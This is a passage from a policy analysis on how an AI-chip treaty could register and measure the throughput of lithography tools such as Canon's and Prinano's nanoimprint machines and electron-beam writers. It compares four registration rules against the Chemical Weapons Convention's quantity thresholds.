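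A broad definition also creates more work in a register than in a licensing system. An export agency deals with a university's electron-beam writer when someone wants to ship it, which may happen once in the machine's life. If a register applied the 90-day updates that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires for chips, the owner would have to report on the same machine at least four times a year, and inspectors would have to check some of those reports.

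## How throughput could be measured, and the undisclosed figures of Prinano's tool

A treaty register would have to cover machines whose makers publish no throughput figures. In August 2025 Prinano, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2017, delivered the PL-SR, which it calls China's first nanoimprint tool for chipmaking. Prinano claims the tool can print lines under 10 nm wide, but has disclosed neither its overlay nor its throughput. A rule based on resolution would put the PL-SR on the register at once, while one based on throughput would first require a measurement or an estimate from the machine's hardware. Any such estimate is rough, but an imprint tool that works like Canon's should be several times faster than the 1.1 passes an hour needed to supply 10,000 accelerators a year.

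### What Prinano has disclosed

Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs* describes Prinano's machine as working much like Canon's and imprinting 300 mm wafers one field at a time. Prinano has described the customer only as a Chinese maker of specialised chips. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025) reports that the machine had passed inspection, but Tom's Hardware expected further tests at the customer before production began.

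Prinano says it has completed initial validation for memory chips, small displays, photonics and advanced packaging, but it doesn't list logic chips. Tom's Hardware suspects technical limits are the reason, because the listed uses mostly involve regular patterns, which tolerate faults better. TrendForce also warns that a line width under 10 nm doesn't mean the tool can make 5 nm logic chips. Chinese memory makers still have a reason to buy it, since Canon's chief executive has confirmed that export restrictions apply to sales of Canon's own tool to China.

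Van Gerven (2025) writes in *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool* that the tool's overlay and throughput "remain unclear". A Prinano white paper says the industry needs overlay below 10 nm and eventually close to 1 nm, so Tom's Hardware guesses that the company's current target is between those figures. A machine at the lower end of that range could align the critical layers of an H100-class chip, but one at the upper end could not.

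The company's June 2026 announcement concerned a different machine, the PL-AS. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) reports Prinano's claim that it had validated mass production of photonic chips on 8-inch wafers at a tenth of the usual cost. Prinano's partner, Shenzhen Litra Technology, plans to use the chips in lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚！国产光刻机新突破* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* notes that Prinano gave no production volume, yield, defect density or outside validation. The Korean news site Digital Today reports that Prinano did not disclose throughput either.

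The PL-AS uses air pressure to imprint the whole wafer at once. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026) reports a claim that this makes it faster than Canon's tool, but gives no throughput figure. The claim is plausible. Abachy's *Nanonex Nanoimprintor Family*, a catalogue listing, gives a time of less than 60 seconds per wafer, or more than 60 wafers an hour, for another maker's air-cushion press.

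An 8-inch wafer, however, has only 44% of the area of a 300 mm wafer, so the PL-AS would have to complete 225 an hour to pattern as much silicon as Canon's four stations do with 100 of the larger wafers. A treaty should therefore convert every speed to 300 mm wafers. The advertised alignment of the PL-AS is only "sub-100nm". If the true figure is near 100 nm, it is almost 30 times the error that the H100's generation can tolerate, yet a register based on speed alone would still include the machine.

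### A definition that inspectors could apply

Measured throughput could mean the number of 300 mm layer passes a tool completes per hour in an inspected run, including loading and alignment time. The next table gives illustrative test conditions for a register aimed at chips of the H100's generation.

| Condition | Possible setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Lines at a 14 nm half-pitch, and a set of cuts covering 5% of the wafer; the faster result counts | The owner choosing a slow pattern |
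| Resist and dose | Inspectors supply the resist and find the lowest dose that prints the pattern | An unnecessarily long exposure |
| Alignment | Each wafer arrives in a carrier and already has a layer from an optical scanner | Leaving the wafer in the tool between layers |
| Overlay | Mean plus three standard deviations within 3.5 nm | Speed gained by skipping alignment |
| Defects | At most 0.1 per square centimetre, counting faults larger than 7 nm | Speed gained by imprinting too fast |
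| Stations | All of them run at once, with separate logs | Switching some off |
| Length of run | At least 25 wafers | A short burst, or a result that one stoppage distorts |

The defect limit is ten times looser than Sreenivasan's figure for logic, because a producer using small dies could tolerate it. A wafer at this limit would have about 70 faults, so one wafer would show whether a tool was near it. Checking against Sreenivasan's stricter figure of 0.01 would take more wafers. A run of 25 at that density would have about 177 faults, enough to estimate the average to within roughly 8%. Neither run would show how long a template lasts, since even the pessimistic estimate for Canon's templates is 50 wafers.

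The timing has to include loading and alignment because they can limit a fast machine's throughput. Nikon's *NSR-SF155 i-Line Stepper* page lists an optical tool's throughput as more than 200 wafers an hour and attributes it to shorter wafer exchange, faster alignment and shorter stage settling.

Inspectors should record both the total number of passes and the number within the overlay and defect limits, because an owner could misalign the tool on purpose to score zero on the second count. A failed run would so be weak evidence that the tool was harmless, especially if the maker advertised better accuracy. If a tool cannot print the reference pattern, inspectors could use the finest dense pattern it can print and record the feature size with the speed.

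The 25-wafer test would take 15 minutes on Canon's four stations, about two days on Mapper's FLX-1200, and most of a year on a single-beam writer that needs 12 days a pass. For the slowest writers, inspectors could time one 26 by 33 mm field and scale up by area. That field would take the single-beam writer about three and a half hours. This method would not work for the FLX-1200, which scans whole columns of the wafer at a time.

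### What the industry's standards already cover

A treaty could base its record-keeping on existing standards. SEMI, the trade association for chipmaking suppliers, publishes two widely used standards for equipment performance. According to SEMI, E10 covers reliability, uptime and utilisation, and E79, *Specification for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Productivity* (SEMI, 2022), covers throughput and overall efficiency.

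Under E10, a factory assigns every hour of a tool's life to one of six states, such as unscheduled downtime (SEMI 2022). This distinguishes a slow tool from an idle one. INFICON's *A New Metric for the Functional Utilization that Drives Cycle Time* defines the simplest ratio, total utilisation, as productive time divided by total time.

Suppose a laboratory's imprint tool completes 2,000 passes in a year, during 500 productive hours. Its total utilisation is under 6%, and at 20 passes and 30 good dies per wafer, its output would cover the critical layers of only 100 wafers, or 3,000 accelerators. At the same rate of four passes an hour, it could complete 24,400 passes over the 6,100 productive hours assumed earlier, enough for about 36,600 accelerators. A register of annual output would list only the 2,000 passes, although the 24,400 figure is the relevant one for a treaty concerned with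 what the owner could do next year.

E10 also sets out how to calculate the performance of a tool with several stations from the performance of each module. This matters for Canon's tool. If each of four stations is available 84% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available at once only half the time. An owner who counted the tool as working only when every station was up would report 50% availability for a machine that delivers 84% of its full output.

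Logs kept under two related standards could supply the raw data. E116 tracks whether each module is idle, busy or blocked, as Kontron AIS's *SEMI E116* describes. E90, which SEMI lists among its standards for factory equipment, tracks individual wafers. Inspectors could compare the two logs and look for wafers that passed through a module recorded as idle.

The standards have two drawbacks for a treaty. They apply to all kinds of factory equipment, so the treaty would have to specify its own pattern, dose and overlay. SEMI also wrote E10 to improve communication between suppliers and users, who usually both want an accurate figure, but the owner of a treaty-limited tool has a reason to log slow running as normal production.

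### Computing a ceiling for electron writers

"Wafers per hour" can mean the output observed from a tool, the output its maker expects under conditions the maker chooses, or the most the hardware allows. The FLX-1200 had an observed speed of half a wafer an hour, an advertised speed of one, and a hardware limit above both.

For an electron writer, the ceiling follows from the charge that each wafer needs:

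**ceiling (passes per hour) = 3,600 × total beam current ÷ (lowest workable dose × area covered)**

The current is in microamperes, the dose in µC/cm² and the area in square centimetres. If each of the FLX-1200's 65,000 beams carried the 0.26 nA that Mapper planned for its larger machine, together they delivered about 17 microamperes. The machine sweeps the whole wafer whatever the pattern, so the area is 707 cm². At a dose of 30 µC/cm², the formula gives a maximum of 2.9 passes an hour, nearly six times the measured speed. The machine could not have reached that maximum, because the formula leaves out loading, alignment and the wafer's return between columns.

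The result depends strongly on the dose. At the 330 µC/cm² needed for 14 nm features, which assumes 4,000 electrons per square, the ceiling falls to 0.26 passes an hour. At 1,600 electrons per square, close to what Multibeam's designers accepted for their finest cuts in 2012, the dose is about 130 µC/cm² and the ceiling is 0.67. Treaty negotiators would have to agree on how many electrons a feature needs before anyone could determine whether the machine was above or below one pass an hour. The lower count is the safer choice because it gives the higher ceiling.

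Inspectors would also have to decide where to measure the current. A metal cup on the wafer stage measures the current that reaches the wafer, but an operator can turn that down before the visit. Mapper expected the same electron source to support ten wafers an hour after changes to the optics, a rate that would take at least 59 microamperes at a dose of 30 µC/cm². A ceiling based on the source rather than the wafer current would have revealed that potential.

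For single-beam writers, a throughput ceiling calculated from the current alone is too high. JEOL's JBX-A9 can deliver 400 nA. At 30 µC/cm², with a pattern of cuts covering 5% of the wafer, the formula gives 1.4 passes an hour, which would make the machine a concern. But the JBX-A9 can make only 200 million shots a second. Even with a single shot for each 14 nm square, the same pattern would take 25 hours, or 0.04 passes an hour. The ceiling should be the lower of the two results. The shot rate is built into the electronics, so an owner would find it hard to disguise.

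### Computing a ceiling for imprint tools

An imprint tool's ceiling depends on how quickly it can finish a field:

**ceiling = 3,600 × stations ÷ (fields × shortest time per field + overhead per wafer)**

Canon's tool takes about 1.3 seconds per field, including 1.1 seconds for filling and alignment, and overhead adds about 13 seconds per wafer. If the owner prints only the 65 or so complete fields, one station can make at most 37 passes an hour, and four can make at most 148. The estimate for ordinary production is 100.

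An inspector can easily verify the number of stations by counting them. Filling time is harder to verify because it depends on the resist, the droplets and the template, and an owner could claim to need a slow resist. The treaty body could instead use the shortest filling time documented for a comparable tool and revise it as the technology improves. Halving the 1.1 seconds would raise the four-station ceiling to about 230.

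The same arithmetic gives a rough range for the PL-SR. With Canon's timings and about 100 fields per wafer, a single station would complete 25 passes an hour. TrendForce mentions areas from 20 by 20 mm up to a full 300 mm wafer. At 20 by 20 mm, a wafer would need about 177 imprints, and the rate would fall to 15. At a slower 4 seconds a field, the rate would be about nine with 100 fields and five with 177.

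The PL-SR would have to spend about half a minute on each of 100 fields to fall to 1.1 passes an hour. In Canon's process, the liquid resist stays within its field for only a few seconds, so a tool running that slowly would be idle most of the time. Prinano's resist may behave differently, and the first machine may stop often. Still, Tom's Hardware says imprint tools generally process tens of wafers an hour for fine features, which fits the upper part of the range.

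The next table compares the three kinds of figure, expressed in 300 mm wafers. Its ceilings assume a dose of 30 µC/cm² for the FLX-1200, cuts on 5% of the wafer for the JBX-A9, and only complete fields for Canon.

| Tool | Observed | Rated or estimated | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEOL JBX-A9 | not published | not published | 0.04 |
| Mapper FLX-1200 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Canon FPA-1200NZ2C, four stations | 90 | 100 | 148 |
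| Prinano PL-SR, one station | not published | 5 to 25, from Canon's process | not known |

The last ceiling stays open because Prinano has not published the number of stations or the time per field.

### Why an observed speed can be too low

An owner may have good reasons to run a tool slowly. Raaijmakers, writing about ASML's scanners, describes how hard it is to meet overlay requirements while customers keep asking for more output. A research laboratory would usually choose accuracy, so its genuine logs would show a low speed. A dense pattern also lowers the logged speed of writers that skip blank areas, which can be more than ten times faster on a sparse pattern.

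New machines also tend to start slowly. The first PL-SR might complete a few wafers a day while its engineers learn to control defects, then many times more a year later with the same hardware. Upgrades can raise throughput further. ASML's rated throughput rose 7% between two successive scanner models, from 275 to 295 wafers an hour, and Mapper planned a twentyfold gain over its measured speed. A register would therefore need a new measurement after any change to the stations, columns, electron source or pattern electronics.

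Acceptance test records are observed figures that are less open to manipulation. When a factory buys a tool, the maker usually has to demonstrate its performance before the buyer accepts it, and both sides want the result to be good. A treaty could require owners to hand over these records, particularly those from before the treaty was signed. The PL-SR passed its acceptance in August 2025, according to 证券时报's *技术颠覆？*, so Prinano and its customer probably know its throughput and overlay, although the figures are undisclosed.

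### What to presume when no figure exists

The worst default would be to leave a tool off the register until somebody measures it. Makers would then have a reason not to publish throughput figures, and the PL-SR would be exempt because Prinano has published none. Presuming that every unmeasured tool is fast would cover too many tools, including hundreds of laboratory writers that take days or months to complete a single pass.

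A ceiling calculated from a tool's hardware figures can settle most of these cases without a test run. The treaty body could accept an inspected run or an acceptance record where one exists, adjusted for later upgrades, and otherwise use the ceiling. The JBX-A9's published current and shot rate alone would put it well below one pass an hour. If the hardware figures are missing too, the body should presume that the tool exceeds the threshold and register it provisionally until the owner supplies them. China's Xizhi writer would be registered provisionally at first, because its developers have published neither a beam current nor a shot rate, but one visit would probably be enough to remove it from the register.

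The case for putting the burden on the owner is that an unnecessary entry means some paperwork and perhaps an inspection, while a missing entry could mean that a machine able to print the critical layers of 10,000 accelerators a year goes unregistered. The owner also has the machine and can resolve the uncertainty at any time.

Some owners would object that inspectors might learn trade secrets. A full test run does reveal a good deal about resist, alignment and yield, but counting stations and reading the ratings on an electron source reveal much less. An owner who preferred secrecy could accept the throughput ceiling instead of a test run, but might then have to register a tool that a measurement would have shown to be exempt.

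If the threshold combines speed with overlay, missing overlay figures also need a default. Under the same presumption, the PL-SR would count as accurate enough to make an accelerator until its owner showed otherwise. The PL-AS's advertised "sub-100nm" alignment could mean any error below 100 nm, so the phrase alone should not exempt it. But makers normally advertise their best figure, which suggests the error is not far below 100 nm, and inspectors could check by measuring a single pair of aligned layers.

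## Four registration rules applied to the same tools

Registering tools by resolution would cover Canon's imprint tool, but also roughly 2,000 electron-beam writers that could never supply a factory. A throughput limit would exclude those writers, but an owner could stay below it by pooling slow machines. Registering only tools that meet all three limits on resolution, overlay and yearly capacity would give the shortest list, but an exempt tool could become dangerous if its owner learned to align it better. The fourth rule would list almost every tool and use throughput only to decide how often inspectors visit, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention uses quantity thresholds. It would miss the fewest tools but create a lot of paperwork.

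### The best case for each rule

The resolution rule requires registration of any tool that can print features of 45 nm or finer, the limit that export-control lists already apply to imprint tools. Makers usually publish resolution, so officials can classify most machines without a visit. A later increase in speed doesn't matter, because the tool is already on the register.

The throughput rule requires registration of any tool that can complete at least one 300 mm layer pass an hour, slightly below the rate one machine would need to supply 10,000 accelerators a year. Its main advantage is that the limit follows from the number of chips a treaty can tolerate. No published proposal appears to classify patterning tools this way. The closest precedents in chipmaking are the American limits on etching and annealing speed.

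The combined rule registers a tool if it can print 45 nm features, has an overlay of 10 nm or better, and is at a site whose tools can together complete 800 passes a year. A secret producer needs fine features, good alignment and enough capacity, so a tool that lacks any of these should be harmless. No published work advocates the full combination. The American Enterprise Institute supports thresholds on several measurable properties, including overlay, but not speed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adds up the capacity of chips in a cluster, but not of tools at a site.

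The tiered rule requires registration of every tool that can print features of 100 nm or finer, and the owner's total yearly capacity determines how closely inspectors watch. If a throughput estimate is too low, the tool gets too few inspections but still appears on the register. Nobody appears to have proposed this rule for chipmaking tools, but it resembles the way governments monitor chemical plants.

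### Quantity thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The convention bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them also have ordinary industrial uses. It therefore sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules, based roughly on their relevance to warfare and their commercial use. Schedule 1 contains those with little or no civilian use. For chemicals in the other two schedules, a plant site has to declare its activity above one quantity, and inspectors can visit above a second, usually higher, quantity.

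The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the Schedule 2 thresholds and covers Schedule 3 in a separate part. The figures for unscheduled organic chemicals come from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

| Chemicals | Declaration above (per year) | Inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
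| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The declaration threshold for unscheduled chemicals falls to 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. According to UK government (2016) guidance, plants making unscheduled organic chemicals are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". The same reasoning would justify registering a versatile patterning tool even if it has never made an accelerator.

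Several details of the system would carry over to tools. A plant must be declared if it exceeded the Schedule 2 threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to in the year ahead, so one year of low production does not remove it from the system. Sites must also declare each plant's production capacity, which the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) define as the theoretical maximum output, with no allowance for downtime. This is similar to the hardware ceiling for a patterning tool.

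The British guidance also shows how to add up the output of several small plants. If three plants on one site make 50, 30 and 45 kg of a chemical with a 100 kg threshold, the total is 125 kg and the site must submit details of all three. If they make 20, 25 and 15 kg, the total is 60 kg and the site submits none.

Inspectors use their first visit to a Schedule 2 site to decide how often to return. They consider its production capacity and how easily the owner could convert it to make toxic chemicals. Owners of Schedule 3 plants report their output only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A tool register could also use ranges, which would reveal less about an owner's process than exact throughput figures.

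### Where the comparison fails

The chemical thresholds depend on what a plant has made or plans to make. An idle plant with no production plans can stay below them, however large it is. A tool register has to cover idle machines, because an owner could start using one as soon as inspectors leave.

The convention also compares each year's output with the threshold separately. A site that makes 90 kg a year of a chemical with a 100 kg threshold never has to declare it, however much it stores. Accelerators made in different years can work together in one cluster, so a capacity limit for tools has to account for accumulated output.

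A kilogram of a given chemical is also much easier to define than a layer pass. Inspectors can identify a chemical from a sample, whereas the speed of an electron-beam writer depends on pattern and dose. Even chemical declarations contain many errors. In 2024, 108 of the 200 industrial inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons led to a recommendation for more information in declarations (OPCW, 2025). Declaration errors caused three other visits, to plants that were not inspectable. Of the 807 chemical transfers that governments declared above the threshold, 567 had discrepancies.

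Inspections are also infrequent at the less sensitive plants. In 2024 inspectors visited 18% of inspectable Schedule 2 sites and 3% of the plants that make unscheduled chemicals. At that rate, a plant in the second group would be inspected about once every 32 years. That interval may be acceptable for a bulk chemical plant, but a tool's owner could add a writing chamber the day after a visit.

### Illustrative values for the combined and tiered rules

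The capacity limit of 800 passes a year corresponds to a cluster of 10,000 accelerators built up over three years, or about 3,300 a year. An efficient producer would need 12 critical-layer passes per wafer and, at an 80% yield, get 48 working dies from each wafer. It would process about 69 wafers a year, which takes 833 passes.

It is cautious to assume an efficient producer, because a less efficient one needs more passes and would exceed the limit sooner. With 20 passes per wafer and a 50% yield, 800 passes produce only 1,200 accelerators a year. A treaty that counts computing power might set a lower limit of about 400 passes, because each of the best current dies has nearly the computing power of two H100s.

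The combined rule's resolution limit of 45 nm is the half-pitch of the 28-nanometre generation, where the draft treaty's definition of "advanced" chips begins. Its overlay limit of 10 nm is twice the error that 7-nanometre wiring can tolerate under the quarter rule. The margin allows for some improvement in alignment after inspectors classify a tool.

The tiered rule sets its limit at 100 nm, a little over twice 45 nm, because a factory can double the number of lines after printing them. This limit also covers Multibeam's previous machine, whichever of its conflicting published resolutions is right.

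The tiers below are ten times apart, which according to NACWC is the usual ratio between declaration and inspection thresholds in the chemical convention. They correspond to an efficient producer building up clusters of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 accelerators over three years.

| Owner's total capacity (layer passes per year) | Accelerators possible in three years | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
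| Under 80 | Under about 1,000 | Register entry, updated after a sale, move or upgrade |
| 80 to 800 | About 1,000 to 10,000 | Yearly declaration and occasional random visits |
| 800 to 8,000 | About 10,000 to 100,000 | Inspection every year |
| Over 8,000 | Over about 100,000 | Frequent inspection and access to tool logs |

Capacity here is a tool's hourly rate multiplied by 6,100 productive hours a year. The hourly rate is the measured rate if there is one, and the hardware ceiling otherwise. A stricter reading of the British definition would use all 8,760 hours in the year, which would raise every capacity by 44%.

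### The rules applied to five tools

The next table applies the four rules to tools with published or estimated figures. The throughput and tiered columns show where using a tool's measured speed gives a different result from using its hardware ceiling.

| Tool | Resolution rule | Throughput rule | Combined rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-beam writer (JEOL JBX-A9) | Registered | Exempt, with a ceiling of 0.04 an hour | Exempt, unless the site has several | Registered; at most 240 passes a year |
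| Mapper FLX-1200 | Registered | Exempt at its measured 0.5, registered at its ceiling of 2.9 | Exempt, with 15 nm overlay | Registered; 3,050 passes measured, 17,700 at the ceiling |
| Multibeam MBX, one chamber | Registered for 30 nm isolated lines | Registered | Registered, with 9 nm overlay on those lines | Registered; 6,100 to 12,200 passes |
| Canon FPA-1200NZ2C, four stations | Registered | Registered | Registered | Registered; 610,000 passes |
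| Prinano PL-SR | Registered | Registered provisionally | Registered provisionally | Registered provisionally; 30,500 to 152,500 passes |

All four rules cover Canon's tool, the only one of the five with published evidence that its speed and alignment are good enough to make an H100-class chip. The PL-SR's entries rely on speeds estimated from Canon's process and on the presumption that a tool with no published overlay figure is accurate enough.

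A genuine log of the FLX-1200's measured speed would exempt it under the throughput rule. Under the tiered rule, the same log would only place it in the third tier instead of the fourth, and inspectors would still visit every year.

Whether the resolution and combined rules cover the MBX depends on the test pattern. Its finest dense patterns are 50 nm wide and its overlay is 15 nm, so both rules would exempt it if inspectors looked only at dense patterns. Treaty drafters concerned about cuts should include isolated features in the test.

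The JBX-A9's capacity of 240 passes is also an upper bound, because it assumes sparse cuts, a low dose and a single shot for each 14 nm square. At 10 nA and the 330 µC/cm² that such small features are likely to need, the writer could complete only about 19 passes a year. A laboratory with a single machine would move from the second tier to the lowest after one timed test.

### Harmless machines on the register

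There appears to be no public census of electron-beam writers, but makers' figures give an idea of the number. The Japanese maker Elionix has installed its writers at more than 400 research institutes and industrial sites since 1975, according to Brandfetch's *STS-Elionix*. Nanotechnology Now's *Elionix, Inc* gives a total of more than 300 machines, probably from an earlier date. Owners must have scrapped some of them, but the market-research seller MarketPublishers lists six other leading makers besides Elionix.

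Two of the seven, IMS Nanofabrication and NuFlare, mainly make mask writers. If the other five have each installed about 400 direct-write machines, the total is 2,000. The even split is an assumption, and the total includes scrapped machines but leaves out smaller makers, so 2,000 is only a rough figure.

Most of these machines could not supply a chip factory. The University of Pennsylvania's *Elionix ELS-7500EX EBL* page describes a writer that draws 10 nm lines, has an overlay of 30 nm and accepts wafers no larger than 6 inches. The resolution rule would give it the same status as Canon's tool. Some writers are used in production. Vistec, a German maker, reports a double-digit number of installations at foundries that work with compound semiconductors rather than the plain silicon used for AI accelerators.

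The throughput rule would exempt nearly all single-beam writers but include fast imprint presses that align poorly. Koch and Patel say the imprint company Nanonex has fewer than 100 tools worldwide, mostly in academic laboratories. At least one of its presses can imprint more than 60 wafers an hour, so a throughput threshold alone could put most of these harmless tools on the register.

| Rule | Harmless machines registered | Tools missed |
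|---|---|---|
| Resolution | About 2,000 writers | None of the five |
| Throughput | Perhaps 100 Nanonex presses, plus similar tools | The FLX-1200 at its measured speed; pools of slow tools |
| Combined | Laboratories with several modern writers | The FLX-1200; tools whose alignment later improves |
| Tiered | About 2,000 writers and most fine imprint presses | None of the five |

The FLX-1200 could not align an H100's critical layers, so exempting it would have been reasonable on the day of the test. Exempting it still counts as a miss because the tool was fast enough to make about 4,600 accelerators a year and mainly lacked better alignment.

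Exempting universities would reduce the number of harmless entries, but it would also leave out National Tsing Hua University's MBX, one of the fastest electron-beam writers on sale. According to LaPedus, the university will use the machine for joint development with Taiwan's chipmakers as well as for academic research.

The number of entries is manageable by the standards of existing treaties. The OPCW listed 5,502 declarable facilities at the end of 2024 and carried out 200 industrial inspections that year. If inspectors visited 3% of 2,000 writers annually, they would make 60 visits. A visit to an unscheduled-chemical plant takes about eight inspector-days. At that rate, the 60 visits would take about 500 inspector-days a year, less than a quarter of what the OPCW used for industrial inspections in 2024.

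The resolution rule would be much more burdensome if every entry carried the same duties. Updates every 90 days, as the draft treaty requires for chips, would mean at least 8,000 reports a year from the writers alone. The tiered rule would require their owners to file at most one declaration a year.

States might still object to registering so many civilian machines. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. A tool register could similarly begin with simple entries and add inspections later, which a broad list would make easier.

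### Slow tools pooled or spread over several sites

The main objection to the throughput rule is that an owner could pool machines that each run just below one pass an hour. The combined rule avoids this by counting the tools at a site together, as the chemical convention does with plants, but an owner could still split the tools among several sites. Four sites with a capacity of 790 passes each would all be below the limit, yet an efficient producer could make about 12,600 accelerators a year with them.

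A registration rule can guard against evasion by counting all of an owner's tools together and forbidding deliberate splitting. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has similar clauses for chips. It allows small unmonitored groups of chips only if their owners don't network them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. It also forbids governments from breaking up a large cluster to avoid declaring it.

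Adding up small tools is difficult, though, when none of them is on the register. Under the throughput and combined rules, inspectors would have to rely on the owner to report that several exempt machines belong together. The chemical convention offers a partial solution, since British sites below the declaration threshold still supply basic quantities for a national total. A government could likewise report the combined capacity of its exempt tools, and an unexplained rise would give inspectors a reason to investigate.

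The tiered rule goes further because it registers every tool's owner and location. Inspectors could look for one company that buys writers for several laboratories, or related companies that each own a few. They could still miss a group that hides its ownership.

None of the rules reveals a machine that nobody declares. Baker reports that early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A broad register helps indirectly, since inspectors can compare it with makers' sales records and investigate any machine missing from it.

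### Tools that improve after an exemption

An upgrade may make an exempt tool faster. Multibeam's MBX, for example, can have extra writing chambers. For the JBX-A9, JEOL USA offers an automatic loader for standard wafer carriers and a connection to coating and developing machines. These options would make it easier to run a laboratory machine in a production line, though they would not make the beam write faster.

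A treaty could make an exemption lapse after any upgrade and require suppliers to report the sale of major parts. The American Enterprise Institute recommends extending export controls to vital components, because a buyer might otherwise acquire a machine in pieces. The same components could trigger a new assessment under a register. Suppliers' reports would not cover parts that owners make themselves, so inspectors would also need to check the hardware.

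Improvements in overlay are harder to notice because they may need no new parts. Mapper's best overlay with the full set of beams was 15 nm after extra calibration, down from 25 nm, and Canon's alignment over optical layers improved from 4 nm to about 2.4 nm in roughly four years. The test conditions differed, but the results suggest that a skilled owner could improve a tool's overlay by a third or more.

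Defect density can improve even more. Canon's published figure fell at least 35-fold between 2017 and 2026, equivalent to halving at least every 21 months. A rule that exempted tools above 0.1 defects per square centimetre would have left Canon's machine off the register at first, and inspectors might not have learned when its defect density fell below the limit. An owner can also, without changing the tool, make an accelerator from smaller dies, which tolerate a higher defect density.

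Throughput can improve with practice too, but inspectors can calculate a tool's maximum throughput from its beam current, shot rate or number of stations. Exempting tools based on the best alignment their hardware allows would exempt almost none, because a writer's stage can move in far finer steps than its overlay suggests. It is therefore reasonable to inspect a tool less often because its overlay is poor, but risky to leave it off the register for that reason.

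### Poor overlay and cut-only use

An owner might try to get around an electron-beam writer's poor alignment by printing lines on an optical scanner and using the writer only to cut them. If this worked, the combined rule's overlay limit would exempt useful machines.

The 10 nm limit already allows for this at the 7-nanometre generation. The wiring there has a half-pitch of about 20 nm, so a cut twice as wide as the line leaves 10 nm to spare on each side. If errors average zero, keeping failures to one in a million requires an overlay of about 6 nm, slightly looser than the quarter rule's 5 nm. A large die probably needs a failure rate of one in ten billion, which requires about 4.6 nm. Variation in line and cut widths would tighten both figures.

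Using a machine only for cuts matters more for speed, because a writer that skips blank areas could move up a full tier when it writes sparse cuts. The throughput test should therefore include a cut pattern, even if the owner says the machine writes only dense layers.

### A state that accepts very low yields

A defect limit could exempt a tool that is useful to a government willing to accept very low yields. Capacity limits are much less vulnerable to this, because low yield increases the number of passes needed. At 20 passes per wafer, making 10,000 accelerators a year takes about 16,700 passes at a 20% yield, or 21 times the combined rule's limit, and about 167,000 passes at a 2% yield.

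The combined rule's overlay limit leaves a gap for a state with a fast imprint tool. Suppose the tool has an overlay of 12 nm, just outside the limit, and prints 12 layers of a 7-nanometre chip. If its errors average zero and each error shifts the whole die uniformly, about 0.3% of dies would be within 5 nm on every layer. Making 10,000 accelerators a year would take about 50,000 wafers and 600,000 passes, roughly the yearly capacity of Canon's four stations.

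This estimate is optimistic because it ignores defects and distortion within each die. A factory processing 50,000 wafers a year would also be hard to hide. But the combined rule would exempt the tool no matter how fast it was. The tiered rule has no overlay test, so it would put the same tool in the top tier.
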